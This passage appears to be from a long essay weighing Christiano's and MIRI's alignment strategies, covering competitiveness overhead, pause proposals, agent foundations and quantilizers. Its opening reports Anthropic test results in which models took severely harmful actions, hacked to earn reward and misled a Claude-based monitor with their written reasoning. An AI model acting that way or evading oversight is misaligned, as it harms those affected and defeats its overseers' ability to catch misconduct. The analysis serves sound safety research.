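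Christiano's side can cite evidence that training makes a difference. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked the way. Employees found a version trained without these tasks more usable, and the company released that version, but it now calls removing the tasks a mistake. Researchers later continued training a half-trained copy of the model with a larger and more varied set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic concluded that current training methods can probably correct these particular failures, but that making extremely powerful models robustly aligned remains an unsolved problem.

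Comparisons between models are less tidy. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic recorded how often each model took at least one severely harmful action:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

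The commenter who challenged Christiano's forecast said that the summer's incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, however much their makers had invested in alignment. The rates here range from 12% to 82% within one company, which makes that hard to believe as a general claim. But the newest models do no better than Opus 4.6, which is older and weaker, so the table does not show alignment improving steadily as models become more capable. The rates are uncertain because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only in runs where they had described the environment as simulated, which it was.

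None of these figures can settle whether deep learning is alignable in principle. A misaligned model shows that current practice is inadequate, but methods its developers did not use might still work. Better behaviour after further training does not prove that current practice is adequate, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect that a sufficiently capable system could learn to behave well wherever it might be penalised. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that evidence from the last few years had made that failure look more likely. He also thinks there is no conceptual difference between a model that hacks a company to earn a reward and one that would try to take over a government. In his view, researchers would learn little about how to fix their methods from more incidents of this kind.

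A smaller result bears more directly on Christiano's plan. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses a Claude model to review records of another model's actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Christiano's informed oversight requires an overseer that is smarter than the system and can see its actual computation. This monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and its only view of the system's thinking was the system's own written account.

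## Whether aligned AI must match unaligned AI in cost and ability

Informed oversight, which Christiano hoped would expose hidden purposes, costs money because it requires running an overseer smarter than the system it checks. A developer who leaves the overseer out has a cheaper product. Christiano therefore wants an aligned system to be safe and also competitive, meaning nearly as capable and cheap as its unaligned rivals. The extra resources alignment requires are called overhead, and a system with a tenfold overhead needs ten times the computing power of an unaligned system to do the same work. In 2018 Yudkowsky had a different job in mind for the first aligned system than Christiano did, so he could accept a larger overhead.

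### Why a few defectors matter

Christiano explained in his 2016 essay why he wanted aligned AI to match unaligned AI. Suppose everyone agrees that powerful reinforcement-learning systems are dangerous, and people deploy only handicapped versions they can control. Any firm or country can then gain an economic advantage by skimping on the handicap, and some people might even prefer a world that AI dominates. If the systems are powerful enough, a few defectors could rapidly overtake the honest majority. Christiano compared this problem to nuclear weapons. He thought people could probably handle it, but he saw a significant risk of trouble, which would be higher if AI progress was surprisingly rapid, development was fragmented or politics was tense. A safeguard that costs almost nothing avoids most of this problem, because nobody gains much by leaving it out.

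In her 2017 list of intuitions, Taylor wrote that safety researchers are a small fraction of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent a more capable kind of AI themselves. She gave this as a reason to build aligned systems from whatever technology is already ahead. If an unaligned system is competent because gradient descent found network weights that score well on some measure of competence, Christiano would look for an aligned system made competent the same way, with gradient descent finding weights that score well on both competence and alignment. If that failed, he would look for a fundamental reason it cannot be done.

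Oversight need not be prohibitively slow either, because an overseer can check a small sample of decisions. If a decision takes a second and a review takes a day, reviewing one decision in 86,400 only doubles the total time. But this works only if the system learns so reliably from the reviewed decisions that the other 86,399 are safe too, which is again the problem of worst-case reliability.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

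Matching unaligned AI in cost and ability is enough only if an aligned system that does so can also keep its share of influence. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving purposes people like. Taylor had argued for this by dividing the people into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 competitors can expect a hundredth of the total, so the human groups together can expect 99%.

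The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. In Christiano's version, an aligned AI copies whatever plan an unaligned AI would use to gain influence, but gains the influence for its user.

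The symmetry roughly holds if the human groups give up resources for safety once, but not if safety permanently slows their growth. If they gave up a tenth of their resources once, their share of the total would fall only from 99% to 98.9%. But suppose the unaligned AI doubles its resources every year while safeguards limit the human groups to 50% growth. Their 99 to 1 lead then shrinks by a quarter each year, and the AI catches up after about sixteen years. These growth rates are invented, but any constant growth advantage would eventually let the AI catch up.

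Christiano called this an assumption because he wanted to find out where it fails. One commenter pointed out that an unaligned AI makes plans for a definite long-term goal. An AI that only helps its user has no such goal, so it cannot simply reuse the procedure that produced the unaligned AI's plans. Christiano replied that he was assuming exactly that good plans for shaping the long-term future can be translated into plans for acquiring flexible influence.

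Wei Dai saw a deeper tension between corrigibility and competitiveness, because an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences also respects the user's mistakes, and unaligned rivals can exploit those. For example, the user may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not something as narrow as an instruction to start a car company. Dai replied that Christiano had earlier used much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences when arguing for safety and on broad ones when arguing for competitiveness.

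Christiano said the narrow designs were only ever candidates for the distillation step, where the model is not meant to exceed its overseer's abilities. The deployed AI would learn from a still smarter AI, which would know everything an unaligned AI knows about which resources are worth having. This removes the apparent contradiction only if amplification works, because otherwise there is no smarter AI to learn from.

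Dai also worried about people who care little about the distant future. Christiano granted that unaligned AIs might care about it more and so gain a one-time advantage. He was especially concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time. This could happen even if researchers had solved alignment, so people might not use an alignment method even if it is competitive.

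### How much overhead each side could accept

In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky wanted a scheme with a slowdown "more like 20-1" than a million to one. Christiano, who was more optimistic about alignment, set a stricter limit. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed".

The factor of a million came from the plan to train many predictors of human behaviour and remove the dishonest ones, since running a million predictors takes a million times as much computation as running one. Christiano knew of ways to reduce this, such as representing all the predictors implicitly within a single network, though he had become pessimistic about that approach.

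Yudkowsky also estimated how much human labour it would take to expose the dishonest predictors. Suppose the simulated workers send each other a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor wants to corrupt a billion of them. That is one message in a million, so it must give its fakes a total probability of one in a million. Probabilities add up to one, so it has to take this amount from the messages a real person might send. If an honest predictor gives the person's actual message the probability p, the dishonest one gives it p × (1 − 10⁻⁶). Each comparison with a real person therefore lowers the dishonest predictor's relative odds by a millionth. After N comparisons the odds have changed by a factor of

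(1 − 10⁻⁶)^N ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000)

Each sample is a day of one person's thinking. Every million samples reduce the odds on the dishonest predictor by a factor of e, about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1000 to 1 against it therefore takes ln(1000) ≈ 6.9 million samples, which Yudkowsky rounded to 7 million.

With a million predictors, some can gain an advantage by gambling. If part of the behaviour is as unpredictable as ten coin flips, an honest predictor gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences an equal probability, while a gambler puts all its probability on one. If a million gamblers spread their bets across the sequences, about a thousand will be right, and each will gain roughly a thousandfold advantage over the honest predictor. To cancel that advantage and still reach 1000 to 1, the developers need evidence of a million to one. Since ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, that takes about 14 million samples,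 or 38,000 years of one person's time.

Yudkowsky suspected that the developers would need 14 million samples for each bad predictor. At one day of human work per sample, nearly a million bad predictors would take about 14 trillion days, enough to occupy everyone alive for between four and five years.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. If the constant were ten, a million bad predictors would require about 10 million samples, over a million times fewer than in Yudkowsky's worst case. Each sample would have to provide far more evidence than in Yudkowsky's calculation, presumably because the developers would pick cases where honest and dishonest predictions clearly differ. Christiano did not give a procedure, but he called the problem a tricky mathematical one of a kind that researchers are good at,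 and less frightening than the others they faced. After another five minutes, Yudkowsky thought he might see a way to use fewer samples by training one network to detect another's fakes, but not if the imitations were imperfect.

The two also disagreed about how much human labour an alignment scheme could require. Yudkowsky did not believe in a future where good and trustworthy governments carry out a complicated scheme with millions of participants. Christiano said that needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker, and that their disagreement was almost entirely technical. Both were stricter about computing costs, because rivals who skip the safeguards avoid those costs every time they run their systems.

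### Overhead as delay

One way to compare an overhead with the lead that one developer has over another is to convert it into time. If the available computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, a developer with an overhead of k must wait

ln(k) / ln(g) years

before running an aligned system as capable as the unaligned one that the same share of capacity would run today. For the growth rate, Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, offers an estimate of how fast the capacity to run AI agents is increasing. Li, who works at the research group Epoch AI, found that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so the table includes both rates.

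| Overhead | Delay at 4.6-fold yearly growth | Delay at 2.6-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 5 months | about 9 months |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 20 times | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 9.1 years | 14.5 years |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the overhead of a method that would align a superhuman system. The formula also leaves out software improvements and assumes constant growth, which is doubtful over nine years and more doubtful over fourteen. If the overhead stays the same and everyone's capacity grows at the same rate, the aligned developer remains 1.5 years behind however long the race lasts. If the overhead increases with capability, the gap will widen.

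Developers have only a short lead with which to cover such delays. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that the gap between leading US companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. At 4.6-fold annual growth, a three-month lead covers an overhead of about 1.5-fold, six months covers 2.1-fold and a year covers 4.6-fold. A tenfold overhead would require a longer lead than any Amodei mentions. That supports Christiano's strict limit, at least while companies and countries race and have similar amounts of computing power.

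Yudkowsky's limit looks too generous by the same test, because a twentyfold overhead delays a project by two years. He had also guessed that difficulties such as X-and-only-X would add two years to a careful project, so the total delay might well be four years. His position makes sense only if the project that builds the first aligned system is far ahead of everyone else.

### One project with a long lead

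Yudkowsky expected to need such a project because he was looking for a pivotal act, in which one system stops everyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Later aligned systems can then be slow and expensive, because they have no dangerous rivals. His best-known example was an AI that melts all GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI. The system must be able to do this once, and its developers need enough of a lead to do it first. He rejected a millionfold slowdown because he did not think any project could get that far ahead of the others.

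Christiano planned for a world with many powerful AI systems, in which aligned ones stay competitive year after year. No single project then needs to gain a decisive lead and use it on the rest of the world. But the overhead of alignment has to stay limited indefinitely, whereas a plan based on a pivotal act requires aligned AI to be competitive only until the act is complete.

Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act". She thinks it carries too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments, so she prefers to talk about an AI defence system against unaligned AI. Whatever its form, the system has to be aligned and capable enough to provide that defence. She also observed that the idea of a pivotal act fits best with sudden jumps in AI progress, in which one developer builds a transformative system before anyone else is close. Amodei describes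 leads much shorter than this scenario requires, though a large enough jump could still create a long one.

### Two reasons to expect a large overhead

Wei Dai doubted both plans. Christiano wanted aligned AI to match unaligned AI built with the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI wanted aligned AI to beat unaligned AI so that the latter could not set off a runaway increase in intelligence. He thought some at MIRI might have chosen the harder target because they were pessimistic about what would happen if aligned systems merely kept up. Dai considered even Christiano's target too optimistic, because complex human values make a system more expensive to design, code, maintain and secure. A machine that maximises paperclips has a simple goal to protect, whereas an aligned one needs a human controller or an elaborate process for working out what people value, which its developers have to preserve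 in every new version.

Dai was almost certain that efficient aligned AI is possible, but he expected it to take much more time and money to build than unaligned AI. His comparison with a paperclip maximiser is less convincing for systems built by deep learning, because their developers do not write a simple goal into them. Overseeing aligned systems and testing each new version would still take time and money, so some overhead is likely.

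Dai's second doubt was about the people the AI is supposed to help. He thinks they may need a sheltered environment and a lot of support to work out what they really value, because they have no experiments or proofs to settle philosophical questions. In 2012 Christiano had imagined giving a simulated person a fairly benign place to think. By 2017, as Dai understood it, Christiano expected people to cope with possibly hostile messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure. An AI that waits for its user to think carefully may lose to one that acts immediately, so competition adds to the risk even when the aligned system runs as fast as its rivals.

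Kosoy's argument is against imitation, which iterated amplification relies on at the distillation step. Yudkowsky had said that copying a Go master exactly is harder than beating him, and Kosoy explained why the same holds for language models. A model that learns purely by imitation is penalized whenever it gives a low probability to what a person actually wrote, whether or not the detail matters. The penalty is ln(2) ≈ 0.69 whether the model gives even odds to the spellings "colour" and "color" or to a right and a wrong answer. The model therefore uses part of its capacity on spelling, style and phrasing. It can even score better with a wrong answer, if it is a mistake people tend to make. Kosoy concluded that a well-designed agent would do the same task with far fewer resources.

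Kosoy granted that the success of language models, which begin by imitating text, partly vindicates imitation. Developers usually then train them by reinforcement learning, which makes them much better at particular tasks. But the result no longer simulates a person, so the safety argument from imitation no longer applies. Christiano had never counted on faithful imitation for safety, so he can accept this without giving up his scheme, but he then needs informed oversight and worst-case reliability to make the AI safe while keeping it competitive. Kosoy also concluded that the more alignment puts an AI at a disadvantage, the more people must rely on governments and general good sense to keep unaligned AI from arriving first.

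### Slowing everyone down

MIRI has gone furthest in that direction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, propose an international agreement to stop dangerous advances in AI until it can be developed without risks such as human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Much of the plan covers how to verify compliance, because the parties do not trust one another.

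If the agreement to halt holds, an aligned system does not have to match an unaligned one, because nobody is building the unaligned one. But members would still be tempted to cheat, since, as Christiano described in 2016, one defector could profit when everyone else exercises restraint. The larger the overhead of the best known alignment method, the more a defector gains, and the members must resist that temptation for as long as the research takes.

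AI companies have proposed something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators employee-like access, but common limits on the pace would require companies to coordinate, in some cases with government support. Without coordination, a developer that slowed down could lose its commercial advantage, which is Christiano's concern about defectors from a company's point of view.

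In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails on the same day as his announcement.

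Commenters under StanislavKrym's post debated what this meant. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and needed the computers for the next stage of work on them. Another defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance that things go well is about 80% if it leads and only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping while the others continue would double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%. The reasoning is valid given the numbers, but every company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it to justify continuing.

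Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the development of advanced AI, estimated how much time the six-week delay gains (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks, though Amodei's stated purpose for the delay was to improve the company's security and alignment.

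A repeated wait has a larger effect. Amodei proposed that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Lifland, the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day wait. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so the 2026 result does not independently confirm Lifland's. The delays are limited because researchers continue to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly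 less capable than the new one.

The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how much overhead such delays could offset if computing capacity keeps growing during them. Two or three days would offset about 1%. The 126 days from a 60-day wait would offset a factor of about 1.7, still far below a factor of ten.

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%. If half of all resources go to alignment, the overhead is a factor of two. Christiano also expected concern about AI to delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in the typical scenario that ends badly. By the same rough conversion, a delay of one to two years would allow an overhead of between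 4.6 and 21. A tenfold overhead falls within that range, so how strict Christiano's standard has to be depends on how long people are willing to wait. The company measures of 2026 gain far less time than Christiano expected, so for now his low limit still applies.

MIRI's position has changed more, from a pivotal act to a halt. A pivotal act needed a project with a long lead, which no company seems to have, and a halt would work without that lead. A halt would also weaken Christiano's 2018 complaint that giving up large-scale machine learning is a handicap, because a handicap matters much less when nobody else is racing. There would then be time for theoretical work even if it took decades.

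No such agreement exists now, and even people who support a slowdown are planning for it to fail. Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If China seems determined to race, the group wants American companies to resume research as slowly as they can without losing. The aligned system would then have to be competitive again, and aligning it could set developers back by no more than what remained of their lead.

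## The case for understanding intelligence first

Long before it called for a halt, MIRI argued that theory should come first. Its researchers did not expect ordinary machine-learning research to supply the missing understanding of intelligence, no matter how well the resulting systems performed.

### Cognitive reduction

Taylor's list of intuitions behind agent foundations begins with cognitive reduction, a technique for resolving confusion about a subject by looking for the algorithm that would produce that confusion in a mind running it. Her example was free will, a puzzle she thought the philosopher Daniel Dennett had resolved this way. Roughly, a mind that chooses by comparing options must treat each one as possible until it has finished comparing them, even if the laws of physics allow only one result. The feeling that one could have done otherwise is then a by-product of this process.

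Taylor thought the same technique could help people design an AI they have reason to trust. Her model was minimax, a procedure for playing games such as chess. Suppose a program can choose between two moves. After move A, the opponent has one reply that lets the program win and another that makes it lose. Move B leads to a draw. Minimax assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so it values A as a loss and B as a draw, and plays B. A careful human player would choose B for the same reason. Taylor wrote that someone could, in principle, have derived minimax by observing what people do in their heads when they play. With a similar algorithm for general intelligence, researchers could build an AI that goes through the same steps as a person who was trying to help. Otherwise, they would need some other reason to believe the AI was aligned, and Taylor found it hard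 to imagine one.

Machine learning lets developers skip the work of understanding intelligence. Logical uncertainty is an example. A person who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi should presumably give odds of one in ten that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because the definition of pi determines the digit, and the theory assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence. A developer could train a neural network on many mathematical statements until it gave excellent odds on new ones. The developer would still not know what makes those odds reasonable, because the method for assigning them would be hidden inside the network. That does little harm if someone can check the network's answers, but it matters more if nobody can.

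### Deconfusion and the rocket analogy

MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares defined it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts. By twenty, Soares had learned these concepts and lost his confusion, though he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor.

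Soares thought that the basic vocabulary of alignment was still confused in this way. He had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining what it means to "aim" an AI at a task. Nobody fears that AlphaGo will take over the world, partly, it seems, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some dangers may appear only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. An ancient hunter who believed the forest was full of spirits was reasoning about the real world, however mistakenly, while a program with a perfect picture of a chessboard is not, and Soares could not say what the difference was. He also saw no reason why developers would have to find out before they built AGI, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

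Yudkowsky illustrated the argument in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website, set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon at launch will not end up there. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks the pilot can simply steer. Beth is studying how to fire a cannonball from an ideal cannon so that it circles a perfectly round, airless planet for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a real rocket out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but answers that anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

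Beth simplifies the problem so that people can prove each other wrong. With realistic winds and engines, she can't even prove that a rocket won't fly round the Earth in a perfect square. Her cannonball stands for MIRI's work on tiling agents, and a second project, adding up ever smaller arrows, stands for logical uncertainty. Alfonso sees no use in the arrows, but the reader can recognise them as the beginnings of calculus.

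The dialogue explains why a safety institute might study unrealistic problems. It gives less reason to think the study will succeed, because readers already know that rockets obey simple laws of motion, while intelligence may not follow simple laws. Soares wrote that most people at MIRI did not expect solutions to alignment to be nearly as compact as calculus or Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Taylor listed the possibility that good reasoning is as messy as biology among the intuitions behind Christiano's work. The history of AI gives this some support, since systems that learn their own rules have often outperformed those built on an idealised account of how people think.

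### An agent inside its own world

The central subject of agent foundations was embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of all of it. She is also made of the same material, so she can change herself, and other things can change her.

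Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment that fits its observations. It gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not itself computable, so no environment it considers can contain an AIXI. Nobody has a comparable theory for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant, both at MIRI, divided the missing theory into four overlapping problems:

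- Decision theory: how an agent can compare actions when its own choice is just another fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models: how it can reason about a world too large to fit in its head. Logical uncertainty belongs here.
- Robust delegation: how it can create a more intelligent successor that will not use its intelligence against it.
- Subsystem alignment: how it can search for solutions without producing parts that pursue goals of their own.

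The difficulty in decision theory shows up even in a choice that any person would find easy. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its only goal is to get the most money. The agent is a program that has access to its own source code and the rules of the game. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though one would not expect it to find a proof that the 5 pays more.

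The trouble comes from the statement P, "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it, take the 5 and get 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the 10. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this from its own source code. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore proves P and takes the 5. It has proved nothing false, and thinking for longer would not help.

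Obvious repairs do not remove the difficulty. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it can find about both notes takes the 10 while the game is simple, but if the same payments follow from rules that are harder to work out, a misleading proof becomes the shortest. Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do does not reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may conclude that turning right would be a disaster, because it expects to be malfunctioning whenever it does.

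Another fix is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so it learns from experience. This often works, but an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. An employer who can read a security guard's source code might overlook a rare, unpredictable theft but would never hire a guard that steals as a policy. A guard that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing is profitable.

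Demski and Garrabrant were not worried that future machines would get stuck on this problem. People take the $10 even when they know in advance that they will, so human decision-making must involve something nobody has managed to write down.

MIRI made more progress on logical uncertainty. Its researchers devised logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims much as a betting market sets prices. No quickly computable strategy for betting against these probabilities can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The method has no practical use in AI, but Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down even an impractical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to such claims.

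### Quantilizers: a guarantee and its price

Some of MIRI's theory is closer to a usable safety measure. Since the highest-scoring option is often strange, developers might tell an AI to settle for a good result instead of the best. But the AI might do that by building a second system that maximises the score. Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, devised a rule that could avoid this, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

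Her agent, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted set of actions, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do them. It ranks these by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it simply imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take. Narrowing the choice to a fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

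probability of an action ≤ its probability in the trusted set / q

The same factor limits the expected harm to 1/q times that of the trusted set. Suppose q = 0.01 and one action in a million is catastrophic. In the worst case, the catastrophic actions all score in the top 1%, where they make up one in 10,000. That is the highest possible risk, whereas a maximiser might choose a catastrophic action every time. The designers need to know only that catastrophic actions are rare in the trusted set, not which ones they are. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

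This safety limits what a quantilizer can achieve. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans a person might try would cure a certain disease. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Its developers could lower q to one in a billion, but the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe would then be 1,000, which gives no protection because probabilities can't exceed 1. The method therefore works best for tasks that people already sometimes do well, and helps least with tasks where a superhuman system would be most useful.

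The guarantee also assumes that the trusted set is safe on average. Ordinary actions may have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel, and a quantilizer could keep most of the harm but lose the benefit. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer picks from the best eighth of its options twice, a harmful pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as in the trusted set. If it ranks whole pairs and picks from the best eighth of those, the factor is 8. Taylor imagined a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as software. Each trade would look ordinary, but a particular sequence of a million trades could launch a dangerous AI.

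Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Carey divided what a designer wants into a written score and an unwritten remainder, and assumed that people's demonstrations lose at most k points on the unwritten part, on average. If the unwritten part can only lower the total, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose k = 1, and the demonstrations score 50 on average, the best tenth 80 and the best hundredth 90. These invented numbers give:

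| Method | Average score | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 90 | 100 | −10 |

Moderate selection improves the guarantee here, but stronger selection removes it. If the unwritten part can raise or lower the total without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee, and a quantilizer has none.

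Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulations where an agent could raise its score by cheating. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. In all three, the quantilizers achieved better true performance than agents that maximised the score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two simulations, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied in theory. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and could only approximate the rule that the theorem describes.

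A decade after Taylor's proposal, Google DeepMind considered agents that optimise less strongly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It did not expect them to be worthwhile, because they restrict planning and execution in general. It viewed more favourably training that limits only how far ahead a system optimises, which leaves short-term performance intact.

### Objections to theory first

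Christiano complained in 2018 that most of this research put off the key difficulties. Taylor had explained the reasoning behind such a view in 2017. Agent foundations often starts from an ideal agent with a precise measure of what it values, then asks how to make the agent more realistic. This leads to decision theory and naturalised induction, but nobody had clearly shown that these are parts of the problem people need to solve. An AI could instead follow people's narrow wishes, such as having a flight booked while staying in control of their own affairs. People may have no precise measure of value and no settled decision theory, so an AI might not need either to serve such wishes.

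Taylor thought MIRI was wary of this idea because it seemed vague, and decision theory might return once someone made it precise. She expected it would not, and suggested testing this with simple mathematical models of agents that have narrow wishes but no overall measure of value, though she admitted that these might be very messy.

The complaint fits some of MIRI's problems better than others. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping a search from producing optimisers with aims of their own, which Christiano also thinks any approach must solve. Robust delegation includes corrigibility and trust in systems much smarter than oneself. The link is less direct for decision theory and logical uncertainty. But Demski and Garrabrant mostly describe open problems in all these areas, so the overlap shows that MIRI was asking relevant questions, but not that it had answers Christiano could use.

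Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a funder that had given MIRI a grant despite strong reservations about its research. He explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), about the part of agent foundations that seeks a full account of how an AI should reason and decide. As Dewey understood MIRI's case, designers without such an account will probably make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes in an advanced AI are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. In a reply, MIRI called this a decent summary but reworded the claim about minor mistakes. Dewey doubted the theory would apply to the AI systems people eventually build, and found it more promising to have AI learn from humans how to reason. He still thought early support could be very valuable if MIRI's approach turned out to be right.

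In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, Christiano argued that MIRI had chosen the harder task. Both programs have to break thinking into smaller steps. MIRI's steps must be explicit enough to run on transistors, with every response worked out in advance, while amplification only needs steps that a person can carry out. He reasoned that because people can do anything transistors can, a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his, but not the other way round. Wei Dai objected that MIRI's solution might consist of an instruction to search for the action that scores highest on one's measure of value, which a person who has no such measure could not follow.

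Dai also thought MIRI's approach might have an advantage, because a good theory could draw mainstream research away from opaque designs, whereas Christiano would always have to compete with whatever opaque system somebody else built. Another participant thought both hopes were very unlikely to come true and asked for stronger arguments that theoretical insight would produce better AI. Soares had compared the insight he hoped for to Judea Pearl's invention of causal graphical models, diagrams that let researchers calculate the effects of an intervention. That example shows that such insights occur, but not how often.

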